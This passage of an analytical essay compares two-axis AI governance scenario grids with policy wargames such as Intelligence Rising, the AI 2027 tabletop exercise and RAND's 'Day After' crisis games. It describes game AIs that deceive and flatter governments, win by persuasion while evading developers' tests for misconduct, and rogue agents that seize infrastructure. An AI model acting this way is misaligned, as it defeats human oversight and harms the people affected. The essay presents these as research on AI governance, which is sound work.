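| A US partnership leaves the deployment decision to the company | Often, where partnerships formed | **No single cell:** the state has a formal role but not the final say |
| A government acts early on safety, then neglects it | Sometimes | **No single cell:** control weakens during the game |
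| States agree to slow down, and a party secretly defects | Few agreements, with defection common | **No single cell:** cooperation gives way to hostility |
| A new US president abandons an agreement | Republican victories over Democrats were usually very disruptive | **No single cell:** cooperation ends after an election |
| The bloc in second place attacks the leader | Quite a few games | **No single cell:** relations are hostile, with either level of control |
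| Nationalisation accompanies an international agreement | A small number of games | Strong control, cooperative relations, for as long as the agreement holds |

Seven of the ten patterns fit no single grid cell. In three of the seven, governance changes during the game. In two others, the American and Chinese governments have different amounts of control. The seven-in-ten ratio can't be used to estimate how many games a grid would fail to describe, because one game can contain several patterns, and dividing the patterns differently would change the ratio.

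None of the patterns settles in the cell with weak control and cooperative relations. Microsoft's secret breach of the treaty comes closest, because the governments have agreed on a common limit but the US government can't make its own company respect it. The cooperation may survive while the breach stays secret, but once a rival discovers it, the game is likely to move into the hostile column. A written scenario could explore this cell for as long as its author wished, for instance by giving the governments a reason to forgive each other's companies.

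### Comparison with the earlier games

Avin and colleagues had reported in 2020 on more than 30 earlier events, each with 3 to 70 participants. Most of their evidence on recurring behaviour came from the new structured game, which groups had played only a few times by then. In the free-form games, international agreements and agreements between companies each came up at least once.

Two of the early patterns also appear in the 43 later games. Players almost always kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous. Cooperation on safety was often necessary for a good outcome. The agreement between the two papers is only modest confirmation, because Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher helped design the games and write both papers.

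In the early games, players tried many kinds of coalition, and some proved stable, including coalitions between governments and between the heads of AI laboratories. In the 43 later games, the teams usually divided into an American and a Chinese bloc, and agreements between the two blocs were rare and fragile.

Avin and colleagues were also more hopeful about common threats. Their players cooperated more easily after a major accident or when an unsafe technology was nearly finished, and could then overlook earlier espionage or sabotage. In the later games, the approach of radically transformative AI also brought governments to negotiate, but the talks usually failed. The side that was behind often saw its rival's success as the greater threat, even if the rival's system was safe.

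## What happens when one condition is fixed and the rest is played?

A grid fixes governance for a whole story, while Intelligence Rising leaves most of it to the players. Designers can also fix one condition, such as a US president who fears losing control of AI, and leave the rest to the players. If they then change that condition and play again, a difference in the results is a clue to the condition's effect. A reader can also compare two neighbouring cells of a grid, but whoever wrote those stories decided how they differ.

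### Four kinds of policy game

Organisers run policy games for several reasons, one of which is to compare conditions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on a review by Bartels (2020), who distinguishes four types of policy game. Any of the four could be about an AI treaty between the United States and China.

- A system exploration game draws out how experts understand a problem and how they expect it to develop. Experts might play through the treaty's first years to find out what puts it under strain.
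- An innovation game looks for options that break with current policy. Its organisers might hope that a player invents a way to inspect a data centre without exposing its secrets.
- An evaluation game judges the players' actions against a standard. A panel might check whether each team's draft treaty covers secret military projects.
- An alternative conditions game compares decisions in different circumstances to find out how the circumstances influence them. Some groups might start with inspectors already in place and others without.

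The 43 games of Intelligence Rising come closest to system exploration. The facilitators looked for patterns across groups that started from broadly similar positions. Causes are hard to identify because the groups themselves chose whether to nationalise a company or sign a treaty. A few groups combined nationalisation with an international agreement, which the facilitators found promising. But players who manage to agree on a treaty may also be more patient or better at negotiating, and those qualities alone could have improved the outcome. In an alternative conditions game, the designers decide which groups start with a treaty, so having one doesn't depend on the players' patience or negotiating skill.

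Designers also have to decide how long the condition lasts. If they keep the treaty in force every turn, they have recreated one cell of a fixed grid, and the players fill in the details. If they fix the treaty only at the start, the players can strengthen it, cheat on it or abandon it. Designers can also fix an actor's attitude for the whole game without fixing any policy. A president who is always afraid of AI may still choose between a treaty and a crash programme to develop advanced AI before rivals do.

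### Nuclear precedents

Researchers used simulations to study the spread of nuclear weapons long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology*, Brody (1963) used the Inter-Nation Simulation, in which people act as the leaders of invented countries, to study a future with many nuclear powers. Role-play suits this subject because the effect of nuclear spread on alliances depends on how several governments react to each other.

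Some analysts had concluded that missile defences make a standoff between two nuclear powers less stable. A later exercise, the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Games*, examined whether the same is true with more than two powers, when coalitions can form. It fixed a different defensive posture for each of its four rounds of play.

If each posture is played only once, it is hard to separate the effect of the defences from everything else particular to that play. If the third play ends in war, the defences may be responsible, or one player may have misread a message. When the same people play all four, they also carry what they learned in the first three into the last. Organisers can reduce both problems by repeating each posture and varying the order.

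### Starting from the middle of a written scenario

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the future of AI, uses the written scenario *AI 2027* to set up a game. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human. China has stolen the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs its own copy. Both sides are using AI to speed up their AI research.

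The designers start play in April 2027 because they consider it the last point in their scenario that is anything like a robust prediction. Before then, they think major government intervention is unlikely, and they doubt that any company's security will be good enough to keep China out. After it, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves. They therefore fix the period in which they expect governments to do little and let the players take over when governance becomes hard to predict.

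Fixing one condition and playing the rest is an efficient way to divide the work between an author and a group of players, but the choice of what to fix and what to leave to the players is itself a forecast about governance. Someone who expects governments to act earlier would want the game to start earlier, because by the time this one starts, it is too late for any player to pass a law that would have kept the weights safe.

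A run takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The roles cover the US and Chinese governments, the leading AI companies, Europe and the AI safety community. One player acts for the AIs and draws their goals at random from a set that includes goals their developers intended, unintended goals, and mixtures of the two. Because a person plays them, the AIs can bargain, flatter and deceive, and so influence the governments that are trying to control them. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, an advanced AI is a technology whose safety depends on a die roll.

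The AI Futures Project has run the exercise more than 30 times. Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In some runs, the governments pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in only some of the runs. Every run has had cyberattacks, some have had an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a third world war.

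The project has published no counts for these endings, so outsiders cannot compare them with the rough frequencies from Intelligence Rising. The cyberattacks are also weak evidence about how governments would behave, because the game opens just after a successful one. More than a dozen tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, which then became the starting point for other exercises, so any resemblance between a later run and the scenario may come from the earlier players.

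### A cautious America and a cautious China

Two variants of this exercise changed which government was cautious about AI. In "Plan A", the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the designers expect the real one to be, and it led an effort to pause AI development by international agreement for as long as possible. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered an AI takeover and American dominance through AI equally unacceptable. The other players acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to act.

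A player who took part in one game of each kind reports that the humans won easily when the cautious United States got its pause, and that the AIs won easily when the cautious China failed to get one. With the standard exercise, these two games fill three cells of a small grid.

| | Chinese government acts as expected | Chinese government is cautious and competent |
|---|---|---|
| **US government acts as expected** | The standard exercise, with more than 30 runs, most of which end in superintelligence | One game: no pause, and the AIs win |
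| **US government is cautious and competent** | One game: a pause, and the humans win | Neither game |

The player attributes the difference to what each country could expect if talks failed, which negotiators call the best alternative to an agreement. The United States had more computing power and more international influence, so without a deal it would probably win the race, though with some risk of an AI takeover. China's prospects without a deal were poor, so when the Americans proposed a pause, China was willing to accept almost any terms that gave it a share of the future.

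When China made the proposal, it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't mind the risk. China could lead on safety, put all its resources into catching up on computing power, and still be in a weak position. It couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

A simple model makes the asymmetry clearer. Suppose that without a deal the United States wins the race with probability *q* and China with probability 1 − *q*, as long as humans stay in control. The winner gets everything. Each government also has its own estimate of the chance that AI takes over and both countries get nothing. Call these estimates *r*(US) and *r*(China). A pause removes the danger and gives China a share *s* of the benefits of AI. China gains from the deal if

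*s* > (1 − *r*(China)) × (1 − *q*)

and the United States gains if

1 − *s* > (1 − *r*(US)) × *q*

Both conditions hold for a range of shares whose width is

*q* × *r*(US) + (1 − *q*) × *r*(China)

If the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning the race, its fear of a takeover widens the range of possible deals nine times as much as China's does. If the United States puts the risk at 50 per cent and China puts it at 10 per cent, any Chinese share between 9 and 55 per cent leaves both better off. If the two estimates are swapped, the range is only 5 to 19 per cent.

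These numbers are invented, but they raise a doubt about the comparison. Even the second case leaves some room for a deal, which disappears only if China insists on a larger share, say 40 per cent. The designers had told the Chinese player to treat American dominance as unacceptable, and that may have prevented an agreement as much as American indifference did. A third game, in which China feared AI but could accept American leadership, would help separate the two explanations.

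Kokotajlo thinks that China could have played more aggressively. In the model, pressure works by worsening America's prospects without a deal. If a credible threat to American data centres cut the chance of a US victory from 90 to 60 per cent, the United States would gain from any deal that gave China up to 46 per cent, enough to meet the demand for 40 per cent. China would have needed to press for such a deal early, because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. A threat meant to avoid war can also start one, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising never saw armed conflict improve an outcome.

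In the Optimal China game, conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres and, with them, much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan even more important, because a month's output from its chip factories was now a larger share of the world's total.

The AIs won largely by persuasion. Once AIs passed a certain level of capability, every leader needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs used each conflict between humans to advance their own goals. American companies had tested their systems mainly for flagrant misconduct, which these AIs avoided, so the tests missed the problem. During a power struggle inside one American company, it came to matter who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AIs' standing instructions. No value of "domestic control" describes that struggle well, since it took place within a company. The player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive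 as the ones in the game.

All of this comes from one game of each kind. The players, their skill and the course of the talks could have differed for reasons unrelated to which government was cautious. The AIs' goals were drawn at random, so the Chinese game may have had more dangerous AIs. Plan A gave the United States a leading part in an international agreement from the start, so the pause came partly from the starting condition. The games were useful mainly for raising the bargaining argument, which is plausible without them and gains little support from two games.

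### A crisis for the National Security Council

RAND's "Day After" exercises fix one event, a sudden crisis involving advanced AI, and put a group of players in charge of the US response. RAND researchers had developed the format for earlier security problems. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) apply it to AGI in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* because they doubt that the US government will deal with AGI mainly through policies adopted in advance, given how uncertain its effects are. They expect policy to develop through responses to crises.

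An exercise takes two hours, requires no preparation and has 10 to 16 participants. They usually play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. An expert briefs the group on the crisis, and the facilitator leads a discussion of what to recommend. In a second turn, the group receives new and usually worse news. In some runs, the players then work backwards to what the government could have done beforehand.

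RAND's exercises allow a narrower kind of play than Intelligence Rising. RAND has written both turns in advance, and the group makes a recommendation to a president who never responds. In the Robot Insurgency runs, nobody acts for China or the companies, so no Chinese player can refuse when the group calls for cooperation with Beijing. The exercises are therefore better evidence about which policies American officials would want than about which they could get.

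RAND can repeat such a short exercise many times. Girven, writing for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 13 people per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a total in the hundreds. Girven describes the goal as preparedness, not prediction.

### Whom to blame for the robot attack

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. They have spread through computer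 systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

In all four runs the players argued about who was behind the first attack, because the answer determined their policy towards China.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Policy towards China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Confrontation |
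| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China's participation desirable |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the AI from spreading | Rapid cooperation |

The players considered these responses incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to help secure the world's networks. They found some measures that made sense whoever was guilty, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning to disable dangerous robots. In the second turn, all four groups regarded international cooperation, including with China, as vital, and they wished the two governments had set up a private channel for such an emergency.

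On a grid, this crisis could start in either column, and a single intelligence report could move it to the other. But the runs don't show what American officials would do if they learned that China was guilty, because the AI was always blamed in the second turn. Players only said they would want the confrontational response in that case. Running three versions of the second turn, one for each suspect, would show what they actually decide.

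RAND also made small changes to the story and the policy options between the four runs of the scenario. The third group had 12 members, nine of them junior analysts, while all 11 members of the fourth were current or former government officials. Agreement among such different groups about the importance of identifying the attacker is more convincing than it would be among similar ones. But if one group had been more hostile to China, nobody could have told whether its members or the revised story caused this.

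The players also discovered how little control their government had at home. In every run they wanted to shut down the infected machines, but didn't know which ones were vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Private companies own and operate most of the systems, and many of the robots might be imports, so the government would need help from firms at home and abroad. It would also need AI experts, most of whom work in the private sector. Some players proposed building physical off switches into the machines, an idea that raised concerns about security and civil rights in two runs. In two runs the players also disagreed about whether citizens should destroy dangerous machines as civil defence, because some feared that they would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

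Smith and colleagues plan to rerun the scenario with changes, which might include letting players identify the attacker quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure. These would be alternative conditions in Bartels's sense, and comparing them with the original runs could show whether faster identification leads to a different policy.

### What RAND's other exercises found about cooperation and control

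In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, the crisis is the race to AGI. American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

Players responded to this one starting condition in opposite ways, which Predd and colleagues attribute to the players' beliefs about risk. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American development. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage supported a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

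The finding supports the choice of variable in Plan A and Optimal China. If beliefs about risk divide American players who have the same information, designers can learn something by setting those beliefs deliberately. Varying the evidence would be less artificial. Half the groups could receive a briefing in which an AI has just deceived its developers, and the other half the same briefing without that passage.

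Much of the domestic discussion in Two Moonshots was about helping the companies. Players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and considered giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. They also wanted a framework for the government and the companies to work together, and enough expertise in government to judge whether the claim of AGI was true. Supporting a company can give the state influence over it, but officials will struggle to use that influence if they can't check what the company has built.

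In Viral Uplift, somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, causing a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. The players' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to target the people who might misuse them. Restricting models means stronger control over developers, while targeting misuse can leave developers almost untouched. Players also had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress, so even a pandemic that an AI model helped to cause didn't settle the question of domestic control. Their highest priority was better surveillance for biological threats, which is useful under either policy.

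In most of these exercises, players acted for the US government. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials in each session played members of a cabinet. Changing which government is played also varies a condition, but the countries differ in so many ways that it would be hard to say which difference mattered.

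RAND has also examined control that doesn't come from the state. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) argue in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time. They suggest that large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business with a developer, and that cloud providers and the developers themselves could keep separate risk departments with clear routes for raising an alarm. An axis with only "weak" and "strong" state control can't represent a developer whose insurer restrains it but whose government doesn't. The proposals draw on five tabletop exercises, interviews and a literature review, so they can't be attributed to the exercises alone.

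### A design for matched runs

The exercises so far have either changed conditions between single games or kept one crisis and changed the players. A more careful design would have comparable groups play from two different cells of a grid. Suppose a research institute wants to know whether a US–China treaty on AI lasts longer when both governments control their developers. It can start games from the two cells in the cooperative column of the example grid, one with weak domestic control and the other with strong.

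This comparison would fill a gap in the evidence from Intelligence Rising, where none of the recurring patterns settled in the cell with weak control and cooperative relations. If players rarely reach that situation on their own, the designers have to put them in it to find out how long it lasts.

Both versions could open with the same treaty, under which no developer may start the final stage of research towards radically transformative AI. In the strong version, each government has a licensing law and inspectors inside its companies, while in the weak version the companies have only made voluntary promises. The budgets, research capacity, election dates and role descriptions are the same. Once play begins, the players can change either arrangement. A US president may repeal the licensing law, a company in the weak version may accept inspectors in exchange for money, and China may leave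 the treaty.

The designers should also check that the players notice the difference. Between the briefing and the first move, they could ask every player how easily each government could stop a company. If the answers are the same in both versions, the groups are in effect playing the same game.

To match the runs, the institute recruits groups in pairs with a similar mix of officials, AI researchers and other players. A coin toss decides which group in each pair gets the strong version. One facilitator leads both groups, so any generosity or scepticism in their judgements affects the two equally. The same accident happens at the start of turn three in every run. The facilitator can also roll the dice beforehand for events that will occur in both games, such as a presidential election. Each group plays only once, because players would carry lessons from the first game into a second.

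The institute writes its rules for classifying the outcomes before the first run. Otherwise someone who hopes that treaties work could count a treaty as successful when the parties had stopped obeying it long before the end. The rules might look like this:

| Outcome | Rule | What the coder records |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the treaty | It ends when a government withdraws or openly permits the forbidden research | The last turn in which it was in force |
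| Secret defection | Any forbidden research in the facilitator's log counts, whether or not a rival discovers it | The party and the turn |
| Domestic control | Strong if the government could stop its companies from deploying an AI, weak if it could not | A value for each country in each turn |
| Great-power relations | Cooperative if the two governments share a limit and neither attacks the other, hostile otherwise | A value for each turn |
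| Deployment | The decision belongs to whoever could have refused | Government, company or both |

Recording a value for each country and turn shows where the two governments differ and when either changes. A treaty that Alphabet secretly breaks in turn two and the governments abandon in turn five appears in the data as both an early defection and a long-lived agreement.

Two coders who did not attend the games should apply the rules separately, using logs with the opening briefing removed. They may still guess which version was played from what happens, but they will be less tempted to find the expected result. The institute can then publish how often they agreed. Disagreement about domestic control would be especially useful to report, since it would suggest that "strong" and "weak" are too vague to serve as values on an axis.

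The analysis compares the two runs in each pair. For example, the treaty might last 5, 4 and 3 turns in three runs with strong control, and 2, 4 and 4 turns in the matching runs with weak control. The differences are 3, 0 and −1, so the treaty lasts two-thirds of a turn longer on average under strong control. All of that advantage comes from the first pair, which is a reason to play more pairs before drawing a conclusion.

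The two versions may also soon become alike. If most governments in the weak version have put inspectors into their companies by turn three, the treaty's average survival may hardly differ between versions. The turn-by-turn record would still show that weak control was unstable under a treaty, and a scenario author who keeps it constant for ten years would need to explain what prevents the change.

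Adding another condition makes the design much larger. After three wargames in which players faced simultaneous crises at home and abroad, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025) wanted further runs to isolate three variables: the number of deaths, the identification of the attacker and the strength of the rival country. If each variable has two values, testing every combination takes eight versions. Changing one variable at a time from a common starting point takes only four, but it can miss effects that depend on two variables together.

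CSIS researchers expect one such effect. They think players will choose a strong military response only after many deaths, and will then be more hesitant against a rival of nearly equal strength than against a weaker one such as Iran. If every game starts with an attack that kills few people, players will hold back whoever the rival is, and changing the rival will appear to make no difference. To test this, the designers need to run all four combinations of many or few deaths with a near-equal or weaker rival, which requires twice as many groups as comparing only two.

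## What do games show that a grid leaves out, and what do they miss?

Matched games would be the fairest way to test a grid, but ordinary games already provide some evidence about the four assumptions behind a simple one: that the axes vary independently, that their values stay constant, that every country has the same value on each axis, and that governance comes from outside the story.

### The grid's assumptions in play

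In Intelligence Rising, domestic control and great-power relations often moved together, as when loosely controlled American companies neglected safety and provoked a Chinese attack. People who build larger scenario sets can partly account for such links with general morphological analysis. They list the values of several variables, compare them in pairs and discard the pairs that contradict each other. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) applies this method to the future of human technology. It scores each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and keeps only those that score 2 or 3, which eliminates eight of the 20 possible pairs. The language model Claude supplied arguments about the pairs, but people made the decisions.

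A panel could do the same for AI governance and might well discard the combination of weak control and cooperative relations. But a consistency score records only whether two values can exist together, not how the world reached them. One government may nationalise a company to race a rival, and another may do it to make the company obey a treaty. Both have strong control, but the first is moving towards competition and the second towards cooperation.

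Keeping an axis at one value for a whole scenario also works badly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the US decision to let companies act freely often fell along party lines and could change abruptly after an election. An author who divides the scenario into periods still has to account for early choices that restrict later ones. For example, if the US government leaves a company alone for three turns, the company may be too rich and popular to take over in the fourth. Most players didn't seem to consider this when they set policy, so the effect is easier to find in the record of a game than in the players' intentions.

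The grid also assumes that countries are alike, but in the games they differed in ways that changed the race. When only the Chinese government was heavily involved, the race could be closer than when neither government was, although China still had to overcome the American advantage in talent. Scenarios in which both governments are heavily involved, or neither is, leave this case out. This is the easiest fault to fix, because giving each country its own axis adds only four cells.

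It is hard to show in a grid how events lead to cooperation. If an author assumes a treaty, the scenario leaves out what would persuade two rivals to sign it. In a game, the players have to find a reason to sign, such as a recent accident or a rival's sudden progress. But few of the 43 games produced an agreement to slow AI development or pursue it jointly, so they are better evidence of how treaties fail than of how they begin.

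The games also drew attention to the theft of model weights or secret algorithms, which neither axis covers. Theft was one of the most common events in all the games, and players who had neglected security often discovered late that a rival had their work. A theft can change who is winning without changing domestic control or official relations.

### One path through the grid

The path below is an illustration and not the record of a game. China has strong control over its company, Baidu, throughout.

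| Stage | What happens | US domestic control | US–China relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft races Baidu with few limits at home. China steals the weights of Microsoft's best model. | Weak | Hostile |
| 2 | Microsoft can't defend itself against another theft, so it accepts a partnership. The US government supplies money and cyber defence in return for a veto over major projects. | Strong | Hostile |
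| 3 | The president can now promise that Microsoft will obey a treaty. The two governments agree that neither country will start the final stage of research. | Strong | Cooperative |
| 4 | American officials suspect that Baidu is cheating. They approve a secret project at Microsoft to do the forbidden research. | Strong | Cooperative on paper, hostile in practice |

The path passes through three of the four cells. Its last stage fits two of them at once, because a journalist would report a working treaty between governments that control their companies, while an official with access to the secret project would describe a race.

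In the third stage, the partnership makes the treaty possible because the president can speak for Microsoft. In the fourth, it makes a breach easier to hide, because the government, which has the best access and might have caught Microsoft cheating, now shares an interest in the result. A reader who compared the two cooperative cells of a grid would probably miss this second effect and conclude that strong control helps a treaty last.

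An author who wasn't working from a grid could invent such a path without players and write it as one continuous story.

### Why planners still use axes

Scenario researchers have criticised the two-axis method. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) credits Pierre Wack with creating it in the 1970s and calls it a very good technique, but says consultants and organisations had made it the default for all their scenario work. In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) found that planners interpreted the method in significantly different ways, even within the same school, and wanted to dispel the impression that it was easy to use.

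In a paper subtitled "Grid or frames?", Ramirez and Wilkinson contrast two interpretations of the scenario matrix. Applied to AI, the grid interpretation could mean that an author derives each story from its coordinates, so a treaty in the cooperative column has to hold. Under the frames interpretation, the author could instead use each cell as a point of view from which to examine governance. A treaty in the cooperative frame might then fail, because the purpose is to find out what cooperation would demand of both sides. Much of the case against keeping axis values constant applies only to the grid interpretation.

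More recently, *Polyscene* (2026) criticised workshops for considering a limited number of factors and writing only three to five stories, which leaves some futures unexplored. Tunnel vision leads participants to the most familiar futures, and anchoring pulls each story towards the first assumption they encounter. For example, an author who begins with hostile relations may treat a Chinese offer of inspections as a trick without asking whether it could be genuine. But players are open to the same biases, so if the first Chinese move in a game is a cyberattack, relations may stay hostile for the rest of the game.

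Defenders of axes can reply that a grid is meant to make people consider futures they would not choose. A planning team that picks its own futures will probably pick those it expects or hopes for, but with a grid it has to write about the others too. In one of RAND's eight futures, a single developer builds AGI and both the United States and its adversaries lose power. Few officials would have chosen to pursue that outcome in a game. An improbable cell is not a flaw, because scenarios in this tradition aren't predictions. Roth et al. (2024) quote a definition of them as "plausible stories about how the future could evolve in uncertain and often surprising ways".

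This is a good defence, and a reason not to discard inconsistent cells too freely. A panel that removes the combination of weak control and cooperative relations because it seems unlikely is relying on the expectations the grid was meant to challenge. Removing only combinations that contradict themselves would be safer.

The defence is limited because a grid forces attention only onto the extremes of the axes that somebody chose. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) addresses this by varying the axes by crisis. It defines six axes with two values each and assigns three of them to each of four classes of crisis. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, the three are whether anyone intends the harm, whether access to the capability is concentrated or diffuse, and whether a human has to approve the action. Three axes give eight combinations per class, or 32 across the four. But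 none of the six axes is the relationship between the United States and China, so a planner could work through all 32 combinations without considering whether the two governments would help each other in a crisis.

### Futures that players avoid

Players of Intelligence Rising often resisted a future dominated by one company, so the games provide little evidence about how governments would respond to such a company. This gap is easy to overlook because records of the games cover only the futures that players explored. Readers may conclude that dominance by one company is implausible when the players only found it strange.

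An author can assume that the company exists and work out the consequences. It may own most of the world's computing power, pay taxes that fund a tenth of the government's budget and employ the only people able to audit its systems. The story can then examine whether the government's legal powers still have any effect. But the author needs an axis for the concentration of power to do this. A grid of domestic control and great-power relations would probably also miss this world, because "weak control" suggests several companies racing with few limits rather than one company that governments have to obey.

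Slow and routine developments are also difficult to play. Jones warned in 1985 that free-form games can't adequately represent the many staffs and systems involved in a real national crisis, and that they rarely cover a crisis from beginning to end. An AI treaty would depend on staff such as inspectors, export officials and the engineers who certify monitoring equipment. If a parliament cut the inspectors' budget by 5 per cent a year, about half of it would be left after 14 years (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), and the treaty might have become unenforceable without anyone deciding to break it. Most games of Intelligence Rising cover less time than that, and few players would use one of their two policy actions on an inspection budget. A written scenario can cover the whole decline in a page.

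### Levine and Schelling on crisis games

RAND's researchers argued over what games can teach long before anyone played one about AI. In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones circulated drafts on the subject through RAND's internal mail. Jones later wrote *On Free-Form Gaming*, and Levine republished the exchange in 1991 as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* because he thought the issues were still relevant.

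Cold War crises suited crisis games unusually well. A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post, explains that the United States and the Soviet Union mattered so much more than other states that a control team could decide everyone else's moves. Confrontations were often short, and the stakes ensured that the most senior leaders would take charge. An AI race also has two leading states, but it may last for years, and the companies are too important for a control team to decide their moves.

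Levine wanted researchers to stop using games as a research tool. A second post by A Horse of Peas lists several of his concerns. He thought that playing a scenario makes it feel more real than the alternatives nobody played, so participants confuse a plausible future with a probable one. He also objected that games combine "ersatz history" with "ersatz people". The events depart from the present, and the players differ from the leaders they represent, so even the hypotheses a game produces may not be worth testing. Levine also expected readers to mistake the results for evidence, especially if somebody wrote them up in the language of a policy conclusion.

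Schelling's defence begins by defining a game narrowly, as having at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows everything that the other is planning, has learned or has done. This separation can produce misunderstandings, bluffs, threats and failed attempts to signal an intention. A single author can describe a misunderstanding, but knows what both sides mean. In the fourth stage of the path above, an author writing China's next move has to pretend not to know about Microsoft's secret project, while someone playing China in a game really doesn't know about it.

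Schelling compared this to a picture with a hidden face. The person who drew it can't judge how hard the face is to find, because they can't stop seeing it, so the only way to find out is to show the picture to somebody else. A game can test the secrecy of the Microsoft project in the same way, by letting a Chinese team decide whether anything looks suspicious. But it can't test the inspectors' equipment, because once the team decides to look, the facilitator's judgement and the dice determine what it finds.

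By Schelling's definition, most of RAND's "Day After" exercises are not games, because one group advises one president. Intelligence Rising qualifies, since its teams plan separately and may act in secret. It fits the definition less well when the Chinese government and its company plan everything together, because they then act as a single decision-maker.

In a later essay, from 1987, Schelling reduced the argument to what he called an impossibility theorem, that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes the essay at length. Schelling conceded in the essay that the other attractions of games, such as motivating people and letting them try out policies they wouldn't yet propose seriously, give no reason in principle why ordinary analysis couldn't reach the same results,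 which leaves the impossibility theorem as the only such reason.

The theorem is true, but it favours games over other methods less than Schelling suggested. A colleague who reads a draft can also think of something that never occurred to its author. Conversable Economist presents the remark as a defence of structured economic analysis, because even a basic model of supply and demand makes its user consider a list of possible causes. A grid can help in the same way, because its author has to write a story for a cell they would otherwise have skipped. Games are still distinctive because the players act on different information, and the surprises come from how they misread one another.

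Jones gave a more modest answer to the charge of ersatz history. He suggested that designers could start a game from current disputes and add only future equipment, since many disputes last for years. Writing in 1964, he expected the Arab–Israeli conflict and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus to continue until 1970, and both did. He thought such games were an imperfect way to plan future forces, but better than some alternatives, such as refighting the last war. His advice is harder to apply to AI, because AI may itself change the disputes. The *AI 2027* exercise makes a similar compromise by starting at the point where its designers are no longer confident in their forecast.

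Levine and Schelling can both be right about Intelligence Rising. Its players may discover a way for a treaty to fail that no author had considered, even if the game provides no evidence of how often real treaties would fail that way. Levine's doubt about whether the hypotheses are worthwhile is harder to settle. An organiser could ask experienced scenario writers to list every way they think a treaty might fail, run the games, and have outside experts judge any the players added. If the additions were few or silly, that would support Levine's doubt.

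Researchers disagree about how much games can do beyond discovery. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Robert Rubel considers gaming more a craft than a discipline, with no accepted criteria for deciding whether a game is flawed. Organisations that have invested heavily in a game also have little reason to criticise it. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) are more optimistic. In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, they argue that political scientists can use games to develop and test theories, particularly about rare events, provided that they deal with recruitment, bias and how far the results generalise.

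### What 43 runs can rule out

A single game shows that a sequence of events made sense to the people acting the parts. If one group goes from a race to a partnership, a treaty and a secret breach, each player found a reason to make the next move, and the facilitator accepted it. But one game doesn't show whether groups would take that path once in three games or once in three hundred. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution makes a similar distinction. She says wargames don't predict what will happen in a crisis, but can explain how and why an outcome came about.

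Many runs together give some information about frequency, though less than people tend to assume. Suppose that an outcome has probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent. The chance that it never appears in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the largest probability compatible with its absence at 95 per cent confidence, set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

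If the true probability were any higher than this, fewer than one set of *n* runs in 20 would lack the outcome.

| Independent runs without the outcome | Highest chance per run at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 43 | 7% |
| 299 | 1% |

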